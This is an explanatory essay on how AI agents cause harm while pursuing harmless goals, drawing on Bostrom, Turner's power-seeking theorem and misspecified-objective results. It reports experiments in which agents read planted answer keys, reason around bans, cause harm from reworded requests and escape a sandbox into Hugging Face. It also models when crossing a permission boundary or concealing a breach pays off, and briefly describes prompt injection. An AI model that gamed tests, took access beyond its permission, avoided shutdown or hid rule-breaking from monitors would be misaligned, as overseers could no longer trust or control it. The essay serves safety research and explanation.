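# How capable AI agents cause harm while pursuing ordinary objectives, and what tool access and containment change

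## What an AI agent is, and why harm needs neither consciousness nor hostility

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next. The model is usually a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and stops, while an agent built on the same model can send an email, change a file or place an order, then continue based on the result. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection by the consultancy Gartner that the share of business applications with agents for particular tasks would rise from less than 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026.

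AI agents mostly do routine work, such as filling in spreadsheets, fixing bugs and trying to pass tests. Goals like these, which are harmless in themselves, are *ordinary objectives*. An agent can wipe a database while pursuing one without having become conscious or hostile to its makers.

### The loop, in one small task

An employee might tell an agent to remove duplicate entries from a company's customer database. The program around the model assembles a text containing this instruction, some standing rules from the company and a list of tools for searching the database, merging two entries and deleting an entry. The model receives the text and outputs the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as a search for entries that share a surname and a postcode. The program runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text, and its next output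 may be an instruction to merge entries 114 and 382. This repeats until an output signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its turn limit. Saying that the model "chooses" an action means only that its output determines which tool runs.

Working agents can be about this simple. Chocron and colleagues, who study how to trace a misbehaving agent to the account behind it, ran a test agent on security puzzles in an isolated environment. On each turn, the model requested one tool, and a driver program carried out the request and added the result to the conversation. This repeated until the model called a tool named "finish" or used up its 20 turns. The model had 16 tools, six of them decoys.

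The model in such a loop only produces text. The surrounding program changes things in the world, using accounts and permissions granted by the *operator*, the person or firm deploying the agent. *Tool access* means the actions an agent can take outside its own text, together with those accounts and permissions. A mistaken output that would be harmless with only a search tool can destroy a record if a delete tool is connected. Mistakes can also affect later steps, because the model uses each result to make its next choice. Suppose the agent merges the records of a father and son who share a name and address. The database now shows one customer, and nothing the model reads afterward marks this as an error.

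### The terms

An agent's *objective* is what it is in effect trying to bring about, whether that comes from an instruction, a score or its training. The employee said "remove the duplicates", but the company wanted one correct entry for every real customer. If the company checks the work by counting the pairs that still look alike, an agent can bring the count to zero by deleting both entries in every pair. This is *specification gaming*, which satisfies the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming of the score that developers use to train or test a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, reward hacking does lasting harm because a model that scores well by deleting both entries will do so more often afterwards.

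An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Making a backup before the clean-up would be a welcome instrumental goal, while gaining wider permissions so that the clean-up runs without interruption would be less welcome. *Misalignment* is a broad term for a mismatch between what a system does or aims at and what its developers or users intended. An *out-of-scope action* goes beyond what whoever set the task authorised, whether or not it helps to finish the task. For example, the agent might clean up the customer table and then move on to the payroll.

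*Containment* means the technical and human barriers that keep an agent's effects inside an intended boundary. One such barrier is a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to separate the agent from other systems and the internet. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, which here would rule out the payroll table from the start. *Rogue AI* is a popular label for AI acting outside human authority. The label doesn't specify why the system acted, and people tend to assume it had human motives.

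### Goals, consciousness, malice and disobedience

When a machine does damage, a goal, awareness, ill will and a broken rule need not all be present. It is natural to assume that they are, because the first three come together when a person does damage on purpose, and the person often breaks a rule too.

A system pursues a goal, in the behavioural sense used here, if its actions tend towards some outcome and adjust when circumstances change. A thermostat does this crudely, and the database agent does it better, since it will try another search when one returns nothing. Being conscious means having experiences. Whether any AI model has them is an open question, but with the same outputs, tools and permissions, the agent would delete the same entries either way. Wishing harm means acting in order to injure someone. The agent that merges the father's and son's entries has no aim concerning either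 man, who appear in its text only as two rows that look alike. Nor did the agent disobey, because the employee asked it to remove duplicates and it removed what its search had turned up as duplicates.

Disobedience is the hardest of these to set aside, because an agent can also break an explicit rule. Suppose the delete tool requires a manager's approval code and the model outputs an invented one. The operator has good reason to be alarmed, but the breach can be explained without ill will, since the agent needed a code to continue the clean-up. The merged customers show that the harm can also happen without disobedience. Ruling out consciousness and hostility would therefore not prevent the loss of customer records, though this doesn't prove that AI systems lack experiences or could never act with hostility.

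### Wiener's war game and Russell's remedy

The worry about misstated purposes predates modern AI by decades. In the subtitle of his *Science* essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffles their programmers. One of his examples is a machine that plans for war by playing it as a game. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wishes for, he thought it more than likely that the machine would win on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, including its survival. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away and has almost drowned by the time the master returns. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of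 Automation"* reproduces both passages and remarks on how strongly they overlap with present discussion of AI risk.

The war machine and the broom both work as designed. They cause harm because the objective they were given differs from what the person giving it wanted. The later thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips is an extreme case of the same problem. A hypothetical machine and a fable are not evidence that anything like this will happen, but Wiener described the failure precisely enough that his description also fits the agent that deletes both members of every pair.

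Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticizes the way engineers build AI. In his book *Human Compatible*, he suggests that they stop building our goals into machines and instead program computers to work out our goals by observing how people behave, according to the summary in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to an evening in Paris when it struck Russell that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. Nobody can write that down as an instruction for a machine. On Russell's view, the machine therefore has to remain uncertain about what people want so that it keeps learning.

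The two kinds of agent would treat the entries for the father and the son differently. An agent with a fixed objective of "as few look-alike pairs as possible" would merge them. An agent that treats the instruction as evidence of what the company wants would have a reason to stop and ask. This second approach can fail when people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, for instance when the staff have been merging such entries carelessly for years.

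### Does an AI "have goals"?

All of this depends on the word "goal", and specialists disagree about whether an AI has any. The dispute came up in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three rounds. Apart from a general question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 125 did so for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

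In the third round, the panel saw an AI-generated summary of comments on that risk. It attributed to one expert the view that any harm stems from "human values imprinted into the model" and that the AI has no goals of its own to blame. Another panellist wrote that no AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. A third objected that the line about imprinted values relied on far too human a notion of agency, and pointed to a story then circulating on social media about a coding agent that deleted a table in a live database. As this expert reconstructed it, the agent was working through a checklist it had drawn up for some larger human purpose, such as moving the data to a new system. The expert argued that an item on that checklist is an AI goal, even if it came about differently from a person's, and that it conflicted with a human goal. Such a deletion might lose a small firm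 a few thousand dollars, but it would cause mayhem in a federal database of airline passengers.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "goal". Those who speak of imprinted human values are asking where a goal comes from, and they have a point, since people write the instructions and design the training. The expert who cited the deleted table is asking what the behaviour was directed at. They can both be right about the same event. The origin of a goal matters a great deal for deciding who should answer for the damage and what to repair, but the damage is the same either way, and the harms at issue require a goal only in the behavioural sense. These positions come from individual anonymous panellists, so they show that experts disagree but not how many hold each view.

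The panel also estimated the probability of harm from 2025 to 2030. Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisational-scale harm to something like democracy. The average probability of catastrophe from AI pursuing conflicting goals was 9% if governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. That was 8 points lower than if they carry on as now, so the figure without new measures was about 17%. On the same assumption, the figure for the category "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" was 21.5%.

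The 17% estimate covers a category that runs from reward hacking to AI that seeks power, so it is not the chance that agents on ordinary tasks will cause a catastrophe. Accidental harm could equally fall under dangerous capabilities or under a separate heading for unreliable systems. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The panel also disagreed more about misalignment than about some other risks, because there is no historical record on which to base an estimate. One panellist expected no single superintelligence within five years, but a growing number of narrow agents, each optimising something like profit or user engagement and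 each doing smaller damage. The possible sentience of AI had its own category, so an expert could rate conflicting goals as a grave risk while giving no credence to machine consciousness.

### Where unintended harm starts

An operator can deliberately use an agent to cause harm. Chocron and colleagues treat that case separately, and classify harm that no operator intended according to its source.

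In an agent-side failure, the agent misinterprets its goal or pushes a stand-in for the goal too far. For example, an agent told to reduce customer cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates them until they amount to harassment. An operator-side failure begins with a faulty set-up or too broad a mandate. A misconfigured price-monitoring agent, for instance, sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. In an environment-side failure, material from outside redirects the agent. In one such attack, known as *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction on a web page, and a browsing agent that reads it begins sending data to the attacker. The attacker is hostile in this case, but the agent is not.

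These examples are constructed, not taken from case records, and the sources overlap. Chocron and colleagues list "resolve all complaints" as an overbroad mandate, and so as the operator's fault, but "reduce cancellations" is hardly narrower when it sets no limit on the means. Sorting failures by source is useful because it points to different repairs. Developers can change the training, operators can narrow the task and the permissions, and either can restrict what outside text can trigger. A single incident may call for all of these. Chocron and colleagues count the 2026 intrusion by an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among the unintentional failures, and it also involved a sandbox that failed to contain the agent.

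### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical argument can show what follows if a system has certain properties, such as pursuing one objective competently and giving no weight to anything else, but it can't show that any existing agent has them. An experiment can show that a particular model did something in a particular set-up, and how often. If the researchers change one condition at a time, it can also show what made the difference. It is harder to tell how far the result applies to everyday use, because the set-up may be artificial. Replication by other people, with other models or other wording, shows whether a finding depended on such details. This is especially important in a field where companies replace their models every few months.

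Case reports show that a failure can happen outside an experiment, and the good ones trace the steps from the instruction to the damage. They can't show how often failures happen, because hardly anyone counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. They are also often written by the company whose agent did the damage. A survey such as the Delphi study records what informed people believe and where they disagree, but checking whether they are right requires the other kinds of evidence.

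## Why a harmless goal can favour harmful means

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, feel no urge to file a tax return, but do so because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

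### The paperclip argument

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to have as many paperclips as possible. He starts by claiming that such a machine could exist. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a highly intelligent machine that values only paperclips. But if it is right, nobody can count on a machine giving up a silly goal as it becomes more intelligent.

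Bostrom argues that some things help with almost any goal, and he discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. If people switch the paperclip machine off, it makes no more paperclips. If they change its goal to staples, it will make staples instead, which is a loss by the standard of its present goal. Better reasoning, better machinery and more steel would all help it make more paperclips. The same five things would help a machine that calculates the digits of pi.

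A capable planner is likely to recognise these connections. Bostrom infers the *instrumental convergence thesis*, that many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same instrumental ones. The argument that this leads to harm also depends on the final goal giving no weight to people. People can switch the machine off, and they use land, metal and energy that it could use to make paperclips. With such a goal, the plan that yields the most paperclips may well involve taking those resources and making sure people can't interfere.

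Bostrom qualifies these claims. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more knowledge. An agent might change its own final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Gathering resources without limit makes sense for a machine that can do so easily and has no serious rivals, but it may often not be worthwhile for agents without the necessary technology. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a more basic objection to one of the five, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has.

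Today's agents do not meet Bostrom's conditions for the large-scale version of the argument, but part of it still applies to ordinary work. An agent that removes duplicates from a customer database would gain nothing from the resources of another planet, but it might gain from wider permissions, a longer run or more computing time. If these would help and its objective gives it no reason to leave them alone, taking them is the better means.

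### Thirty-two paperclips

Giving a machine a more modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom argues that a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could still use extra resources to keep checking the count indefinitely, as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action had a greater expected benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1, the machine is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each inspection (with any repairs) removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection is then worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. If the objective subtracts 0.001 for each inspection, the machine inspects once and stops. If there is no penalty, another inspection is always worthwhile. A bounded task is therefore much safer when the objective itself penalises effort and side effects. The operator's electricity bill doesn't limit the inspections unless the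 objective includes it.

Another remedy is *satisficing*, which means settling for any result that is good enough. A machine that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success would stop before the first inspection. It would have no reason to go on indefinitely, but it could still choose a harmful plan. If the first plan that meets the threshold involves borrowing a colleague's account, a satisficing agent will follow it, and on a hard task that may be the only plan good enough.

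### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have dismissed this worry as a projection of human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested that objection in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by studying optimal behaviour in a mathematical model that contains no instincts.

The model is a finite *Markov decision process*. The world has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent, which always knows where it is, picks from a finite number of actions that lead to other states with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over possible reward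 functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one neighbour has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

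The theorem concerns what "most" reward functions favour. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of two rooms or in permanent shutdown. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, shutdown is best in only one arrangement in ten. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets meet certain conditions on how they connect to the rest of the world, then for any reward function at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since shutdown is usually a state with no way out, optimal policies tend to avoid it.

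This kind of power can look benign. By the same reasoning, an optimal policy for a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options. Seeking power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the action that leads to more POWER has only a one-third probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

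"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures but does not prove that optimal policies will gather resources at other agents' expense. Its results are also limited because most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and trained policies are rarely optimal. The paper uses a lottery to show the difference between what an optimal policy could do and what a real agent can do. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who doesn't know the number has the power to win.

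Researchers disagree about how much this last gap matters. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the tasks the developers used, rather than computing the best policy for a reward function, so the trained model may not systematically keep its options open. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too, since the field works to bring those policies closer to optimal ones. In a forum comment, Elstner reads the theorem more narrowly, as a claim about picking agents from a large collection, and points to later work by Victoria Krakovna as better support for claims about particular trained agents. The safest reading is that the theorem describes a tendency to keep options open that grows as training gets better at raising the score.

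### From useful means to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predictions of an AI takeover need a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish this third claim and shows at most that an agent already doing something terrible would be hard to stop.

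He also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Once Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. If defenders accept this, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, they have given up the idea that the number of states predicts behaviour. This is a serious objection because it shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

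Another limitation is that the theorem covers rearranged values, while an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't show he came close to being a robber, because nobody assigned his values at random. Developers don't pick an AI's values at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

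For ordinary agents, a simpler reply doesn't rely on random goals. The operator knows roughly what the agent's objective is. If the agent scores only by finishing a task, it gets nothing when someone switches it off halfway, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown, however many other reward functions would favour it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also argues for the direction of this incentive without assuming any distribution over goals. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, isn't enough to predict what an agent will do.

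Several philosophers hold views close to that position. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random, and finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, though other considerations can outweigh them. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that an agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason not to disempower people, since disempowering them would leave it with fewer agents to interact with. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that the claim may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals one can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of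 gaining near-absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the example of nation-states to show that an agent may seek power without obliterating every competitor.

The critics seriously weaken the inference from "power is useful" to "AI will destroy us", which needs further premises about what a system values and how strongly. Their objections have much less force against the narrower claim that taking extra access can be the best way to finish a task. For an agent filling in a spreadsheet, that depends on how much the extra access helps and what reasons the agent has not to take it.

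### What the objective leaves out

An agent can also cause harm without acquiring anything or resisting anyone. This can happen whenever its objective leaves out something people care about that competes for resources with the things the objective includes.

Suppose a company's agent spends 100 hours of processing time a week on customer complaints, some of it closing complaints and the rest checking that the answers are right. Each extra hour on either activity adds less value than the one before, so let the value of each activity be the square root of the hours spent on it. The company wants the highest total value from the two activities, but the agent's objective is to raise a dashboard figure that measures only the closing of complaints.

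| Hours closing complaints | Hours checking answers | Measured score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the agent starts with 20 hours on closing complaints, moving the first 30 hours over from checking raises both the score and the real value. A manager who looked at these early results would conclude that the objective works. After that, the score keeps rising while the real value falls. The company therefore gets the worst result from the agent that pursues the objective best, while an agent too weak to get beyond 60 hours would do hardly any damage.

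Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limits on what is feasible force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine improves the world by that measure. They prove that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will have fallen to its lowest possible value. Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. When the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, overall value to the designer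 rises at first and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

The loss may be tolerable when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum. In the complaints example, the company loses about a quarter of the value it started with, because checking can't fall below zero hours. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any fixed, incomplete objective then drives the real value below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. Wiener's war machine fits this pattern, because it wins on points even though the country is lost.

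Companies usually revise their objectives over time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what such correction can achieve. If the machine leaves unchanged every attribute that the objective omits, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. But nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. Alternatively, a person can check at regular intervals and either revise the objective or switch the machine off. If there is no limit on the damage the machine might do between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, and it then produces nothing. Each round does leave the person better off if the machine wastes no resources, the objective always names the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the world changes little between checks.

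An agent that takes thousands of actions before anyone looks at its work doesn't meet the condition about speed. The remedy also assumes that the agent won't hinder the person who revises its objective, and that assumption would fail if the agent had an instrumental reason to keep its present goal.

### When the honest route is blocked

Now suppose that an agent's task is to fix a bug, and the file it needs belongs to an account that it has no permission to enter. If it stops and reports the problem, it scores 0. If it goes into the account anyway, it succeeds with probability *p* and scores 1. Someone detects the intrusion with probability *d*, and detection costs the agent *c*. The expected score for crossing the line is *p* − *d* × *c*, so an agent that only maximises its score crosses whenever *p* is greater than *d* × *c*. (This lets the agent keep its point even after detection. If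 detection also cancels the point, and is equally likely whether or not the attempt succeeds, *p* becomes *p* × (1 − *d*).)

With a 60% chance of success, a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 3, crossing is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is more than 0. The table changes one or two values at a time.

| Situation | Crossing the line | Staying inside it | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0 | Crossing |
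| Chance of detection rises to 30% | −0.3 | 0 | Staying inside |
| Nobody is watching | 0.6 | 0 | Crossing |
| An honest attempt works half the time | 0.3 | 0.5 | Staying inside |
| The agent gives the rule a weight of 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Staying inside |
| The same weight, and nobody is watching | 0.1 | 0 | Crossing |

Crossing is attractive in the starting case because the task is impossible by honest means. If the agent had an honest method that worked half the time, it would do better to use that. Developers can therefore cause harm without noticing, by setting a task that has no permitted solution and scoring every failure as 0. They could instead give some credit for accurately reporting that the task can't be done. In this example, any credit above 0.3 would make reporting a better choice than crossing. But if the credit is too high, the agent does better by declaring hard tasks impossible.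 A credit of 0.4 would make it give up on any task that it could solve honestly only 20% of the time. If the forbidden route can't work either, *p* is 0 and the agent gains nothing by crossing, but an agent that overestimates *p* may still try.

When nobody is watching, *d* is 0 and the penalty drops out of the calculation, so a penalty of 3 million deters the agent no more than a penalty of 3. Even with some monitoring, an agent can improve its expected score either by following the rules or by making detection less likely, so heavier penalties alone can favour concealment.

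A weight on the rule itself works differently, because it counts against the agent every time it breaks the rule, whether or not anyone finds out. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank he could safely rob is a human example. In the last two rows of the table, a weight of 0.5 is enough to stop the agent from breaking the rule when there is some risk of detection, but not when there is none. Even a larger weight could fail if the prize were large enough. A stricter design would exclude forbidden actions from the comparison, so that the agent would not choose them however high they might score. The agent would still have to recognise that an action is forbidden, and nobody can write down every boundary in advance.

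If crossing earns more reward during reinforcement learning, training favours it, even if nothing in the model resembles this calculation. Researchers have measured how often models game harmless tasks, and agents have encountered real blocked tasks in training, but the numbers above are invented and show only the direction of the pressure.

### An adviser with no tools

One way to prevent harm from agents' actions might be to build systems that only advise, sometimes called *tool AI*. Such a system would produce a plan and leave people to decide whether to carry it out. In the blocked task, it could recommend going into the other account but couldn't do so itself. This is an advantage because people can reject a bad plan after reading it, but they can seldom undo a bad action.

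The counter-argument is that a strong search for plans is dangerous, whoever carries them out. If one plan in a thousand achieves the goal through an out-of-scope shortcut, and these plans score best, a system that considers ten plans at random will find one about 1% of the time. A system that considers five thousand will find one about 99% of the time, and will then recommend it. This can happen even if the system has no drive to survive or gain power, as long as its objective doesn't penalise the shortcut. Like the paperclip argument, this argument assumes that harmful means are often more effective. If the best-scoring plans are harmless, a stronger search does no damage of this kind.

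Preventing harm then depends largely on the people who review the plans. Stuart Russell, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, imagines a system that gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials, because its goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible. Any reviewer would reject that plan immediately, but harm would be harder to spot in a plan with 400 technical steps, especially if it came from how some of the steps combine.

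Thorstad offers some evidence that language models don't search in this blind way. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused on moral grounds. A model that has learned from human writing starts from plans that people might propose, which makes many of the monstrous ones unlikely. But this was a single conversation, and Thorstad suggested the harmful plan himself, so the model only had to reject it, which is easier than avoiding such a plan during a long search that rewards success.

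An adviser also tends to become an agent, because approving every step is slow and letting the model run with tools takes little more than the simple loop that drives any agent. Even an adviser that never gets tools can have an incomplete objective. If developers train it on how often people accept its plans, without measuring whether the plans are sound, training favours plans that reviewers like, including some they would reject if they understood them.

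## Experiments that give agents harmless tasks

The calculation about the blocked task used invented numbers. To find out what real models do, researchers give them harmless tasks in isolated or simulated environments and record what happens. The share of runs in which researchers found harm has ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model, the wording of the task and how hard the researchers searched for failures.

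### Ordinary requests, slightly reworded

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, tested computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs on a person's behalf. They call an agent's behaviour "unintended" only if it meets four criteria. It must depart from what the user wanted, as inferred from the request. The request and everything else the agent reads must be free of malicious material, which rules out prompt injection. The behaviour must be unsafe. Finally, it must be more than a slip, such as hitting Delete when the agent meant to click Save. Behaviour meets this last criterion if the agent's reasoning shows it working towards the harmful result. In their main example, a user asks for an account with restricted rights, and the agent weakens a login setting for the entire machine because it takes the wider change to be part of the job.

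The last criterion relies on the reasoning text that many models write before they act, which may not reflect how a model arrived at the action. One agent in the study, OpenAI's Operator, writes none, so the researchers had to judge it by its actions alone.

To vary the instructions, Jones and colleagues started from 66 harmless tasks in OSWorld, a standard set of tests for computer-use agents. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task and reworded the request slightly to make each harm more likely. Other models scored the reworded requests and removed any that a real user would be unlikely to write, that asked for the harm outright, or that had no harmless interpretation. This left 361 pairs of a possible harm and a reworded request. An agent then carried out each request. If it did nothing harmful, a model revised the wording based on what the agent had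 done, for up to ten rounds.

For comparison, the researchers ran every original task five times with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and with Operator. For these two agents, they reported only tasks where the original wording had caused no harm. The reworded requests led Haiku to cause harm in up to 72.5% of pairs on tasks within the operating system and up to 60.8% on tasks involving several applications. Operator's figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. Claude 4.5 Opus, a more capable model, reached 85.0% and 86.7% on a random sample of 120 pairs, but for Opus the researchers did not screen out tasks that might cause harm in their original wording. Most of the harm was of low or medium severity, but the automatic evaluator rated the harm high or critical in about one in ten of Haiku's pairs.

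These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong, because the method searches for wordings that lead to harm, and most of its successes came only after at least one revision. If each wording had a 10% chance of causing harm, ten different wordings would produce at least one harmful run about 65% of the time. The evaluator also overcounts harm. Three researchers checked runs it had flagged as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them. It seldom missed harm. The researchers also checked 50 runs it had judged harmless and agreed with it on 98% of them.

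A follow-up gives better evidence that the weakness is general. Jones and colleagues took 117 reworded requests that people had confirmed led a Claude agent to cause harm, and gave them unchanged to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm at least once. Vague cleanup requests, such as "Remove the duplicates", were a recurring cause because agents deleted more than the user had meant.

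### An answer key within reach

Researchers can count cheating more reliably if they plant an opportunity to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) adapted 89 programming and computing tasks by adding a folder to each that contained the official solution and the tests for marking the agent's work, as if someone had left them there by mistake. They also added software that recorded every access to these files, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the agent was doing. The count is a lower bound on reward hacking, because the software can't detect other ways of cheating.

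Five models attempted every task under five versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told of a possible leak | Solutions and tests forbidden | Folder forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
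| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The results in the no-warning column are the least damning. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for, so an agent that opened them was using a shortcut nobody had ruled out. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

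The second column is closer to what a developer faces, since a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't describe a leak that nobody knows about. Asking the agent not to cheat cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but this could be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs. Its 14 violations in 86 runs after an explicit ban are harder to dismiss. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned its way around the same ban by noting that it forbade reading the files but not running them, which is specification gaming applied to the safety rule itself.

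Agents cheated more on harder tasks, as one would expect if cheating is more useful when honest work is less likely to succeed. But in half of the runs with cheating that Roth and colleagues analysed, the cheating began within the first quarter of the run, so these agents were not using the answer key as a last resort.

A model's cheating rate on one such test is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the stated task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, none exceeded 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often when the answer key was left where agents could find it and least often on ImpossibleBench.

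### A spreadsheet with missing data

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models got out of an isolated security test and into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) broke the agents' behaviour into four steps and tested each separately, using publicly available models in simplified copies of the original environment.

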